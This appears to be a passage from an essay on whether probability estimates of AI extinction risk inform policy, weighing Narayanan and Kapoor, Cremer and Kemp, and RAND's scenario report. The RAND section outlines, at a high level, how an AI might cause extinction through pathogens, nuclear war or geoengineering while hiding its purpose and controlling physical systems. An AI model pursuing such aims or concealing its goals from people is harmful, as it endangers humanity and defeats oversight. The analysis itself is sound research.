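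Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They argue, reasonably, that people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts. Their argument about incentives is weaker. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a figure towards the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. They would get the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the average, about 5%. That is about 500 times the lower figure and half the higher one, but it is the correct probability given what the forecaster believes. It would be too high only if the forecaster gave the 10% figure too much weight.

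### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Hickman (2024), who disclosed that she worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, answered in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy. One of her arguments is that numerical forecasts create accountability, since they make it possible to track who predicts AI progress well. She also points out that they can complement scenario planning. Accountability is a good reason to collect forecasts of AI progress, but Narayanan and Kapoor already favour those, and say that past success at predicting milestones is evidence of future success at the same task. Hickman's argument would apply to extinction estimates only if skill at predicting AI progress carried over to them, and forecasters' short-run accuracy in the tournament has so far shown no relation to their estimates of long-term risk.

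Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader commenting below their essay asked how they know that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader thought policies should also help on balance if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. This is a respectable political principle, and supporters of quantification partly share it. Beard and colleagues open their review with the astronomer Carl Sagan's demand for higher standards of evidence for apocalyptic predictions. But a burden of proof is a rule for what to do when evidence is missing, and it doesn't show that the risk is low. People who might die in a catastrophe could also ask a government to justify leaving them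 exposed.

A further comment under the essay points out that anyone who uses these estimates needs a baseline, which is hard to define for AI. To judge how much a measure would change the risk, an official has to know what the risk would be without it. For asteroids the baseline is simple, because an asteroid stays on its course if people do nothing. AI exists only if people build it, so doing nothing can't serve as the baseline. "AI without safety work" isn't a realistic baseline either, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development.

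A survey can ask for the probability of a catastrophe under each of two policies, much as the 2026 panel gave separate answers for slow and rapid progress. Such answers could inform policy, although the commenter concluded that probabilities are useless for AI risk. The panel's estimates were higher for rapid progress, but a law slowing progress wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by the full difference. In some futures, progress might be slow because AI turned out to be harder to build, which could make it safer for reasons other than the slower pace.

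### Whose values and whose judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably accept a number backed by good evidence. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked at research centres devoted to existential risk, have objections that better evidence would not remove. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), they argue that an estimate of existential risk depends on a view about which futures are worth having. In one of Bostrom's later definitions, for example, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity". Under that definition, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

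Ord's widely quoted estimate of one in six can mislead because it is for an existential catastrophe in the coming century, which includes permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report it as the chance of extinction. Someone with a different view of humanity's potential could also agree with Ord about every event of the next hundred years and still arrive at a different number.

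Values matter even more when an analyst multiplies a probability by what is at stake. Cremer and Kemp cite a calculation in which Bostrom allows a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could exist in the future. Lowering the risk of losing that future by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, then saves 10³² lives on average:

0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³²

If the probability were one in a trillion instead of 1%, the result would still be 10²² lives, far more than the number of people now alive. Almost any probability would therefore give the same advice. The advice depends mainly on the assumption about future people, which Cremer and Kemp doubt that most of the world shares.

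These objections are strong against some numbers and much weaker against others. An estimate of the chance that everybody dies, or that a tenth of humanity dies within five years, doesn't depend on a theory of human potential. Cremer and Kemp themselves recommend studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of different futures. Removing the numbers wouldn't remove value judgments, because the choice of scenario classes also depends on such judgments.

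Cremer and Kemp themselves rely on judgements of likelihood. They suggest a plausibility threshold so that researchers don't spend effort on highly improbable events, and applying it requires at least a rough idea of an event's probability. They also compare estimates of 0 to 0.05% per century for natural extinction with much higher estimates for existential catastrophe, and ask why so few people in the field discuss stopping dangerous technologies. The comparison is a good use of rough figures, although the two sets describe different events.

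Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to involve a more varied group of researchers and to have assemblies of ordinary citizens deliberate on policies before governments adopt them. The case for wider participation is clearest in decisions about which risks are worth taking, since the people who bear a risk have a claim to be heard. Cremer and Kemp think it would also improve judgements of fact, and cite work by Hong and Page in which diverse groups solved problems more accurately than less diverse groups whose members were individually better. That advantage depends on members having something relevant to contribute. A quick opinion poll would not be enough, given how much the public's estimates of extinction risk changed with the question's format and examples.

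### Scenarios without probabilities

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* takes a middle course by analysing scenarios without assigning probabilities. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that his team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone, but not whether one would try.

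The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberately making the climate unliveable). Vermeer's team thought that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. They worried more about pathogens, but even a disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, whom an AI would still have to reach. Vermeer calls the scenarios "immensely challenging" to carry out. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people's help while hiding its purpose, and keep running without people to maintain it.

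A list of extinction scenarios is useful for prevention. A government doesn't need to know how likely extinction is to keep AI away from the systems that launch missiles, or to watch for machines that no longer need human maintenance.

The report could not determine whether extinction from pathogens was likely but, as The Sociable quotes it, "cannot rule out the possibility". That phrase excludes only a probability of zero, so it is consistent with both small and large probabilities. Before ten tosses of a fair coin, for example, we can't rule out getting ten heads, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000, or at least one head, which has a chance of 99.9%.

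Describing a scenario as "immensely challenging" does not establish how probable it is. Climbing Mount Everest is immensely challenging, but hundreds of capable, prepared and determined people do it every year. How often a difficult thing happens depends on who attempts it, how capable they are and how many attempts they get. RAND had set aside the question of whether an AI would try, yet ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reported Vermeer as saying that extinction was "highly unlikely". He may well believe that, but it doesn't follow from the difficulty of the scenarios.

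The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, thought RAND was overconfident in the other direction. Its response, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that an AI in control of society wouldn't need any of the three methods. Such an AI could order one part of the population to kill another, and it could take as long as it liked. This criticism is fair, because showing that three methods are difficult doesn't show that all methods are. But the argument assumes that people have lost control. Forecasters disagree in large part about how likely that is, and neither side's scenarios provide an estimate.

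### What officials do with a published number

How informative the estimates are and whether officials should see them are separate questions, and different evidence bears on each. Someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the estimates contain little information and still want officials to see them, with their weaknesses explained, or could think the estimates fairly good and still want them kept out of politics. Scores on resolved questions, the spread of answers and how far estimates move when new evidence arrives help to show how informative the numbers are, but not how a minister will react to them.

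The evidence about how policymakers react to such estimates is mostly anecdotal. Lina Khan, then head of the American competition regulator, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of an AI disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would set the limit for optimism about a thousand times lower, at roughly 0.015%. They consider the exercise pointless because policymakers turn experts' numbers back into the vague fears they came from. But the example also supports giving numbers, because if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have learned that she meant 15%.

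Beard and colleagues say that it often seems easier to win agreement for one well-known person's judgement than for a collective estimate, and that overconfident results from a small group of experts are received at least as well as careful surveys that report their uncertainty. Researchers then have a reason to leave the uncertainty out, since admitting it can make them look less credible. If they are right, officials won't necessarily receive the best estimates available.

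Cremer and Kemp fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. They note that the United States passed the Patriot Act, which granted sweeping security powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found higher death tolls where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is evidence about what frightened governments do, but not about the effect of publishing probability estimates. An estimate of 0.1% might frighten people who had never considered the danger and calm those who had assumed it was 20%.

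An experiment could separate the effect of including a number from the effect of stating its uncertainty. Researchers could give officials the same briefing with a single figure, with a range and a statement of confidence, or with no number, and compare what the officials decide to fund. If officials made worse choices with a single figure than with a range, that would be a reason to publish ranges, even if both came from the same forecasts.

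The opponents agree on some of what should accompany a number. Beard and colleagues want researchers to set out their reasoning and their uncertainty. Cremer and Kemp ask for the moral and factual assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor would let forecasters keep publishing but want them to explain their process and evidence, and they praise the tournament for providing this explanation. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only an average.

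The remaining disagreement about probabilities matters more for some policies than for others. A city that improves its hospitals will benefit whether the chance of an engineered pandemic is 3% or close to zero, so officials can approve the work without agreeing on the number. A ban on a whole line of AI research could give up large benefits if the risk is negligible and save billions of lives if it is high. The decision about a ban therefore depends far more on the probability, even though the evidence for the probability is weakest in that case.
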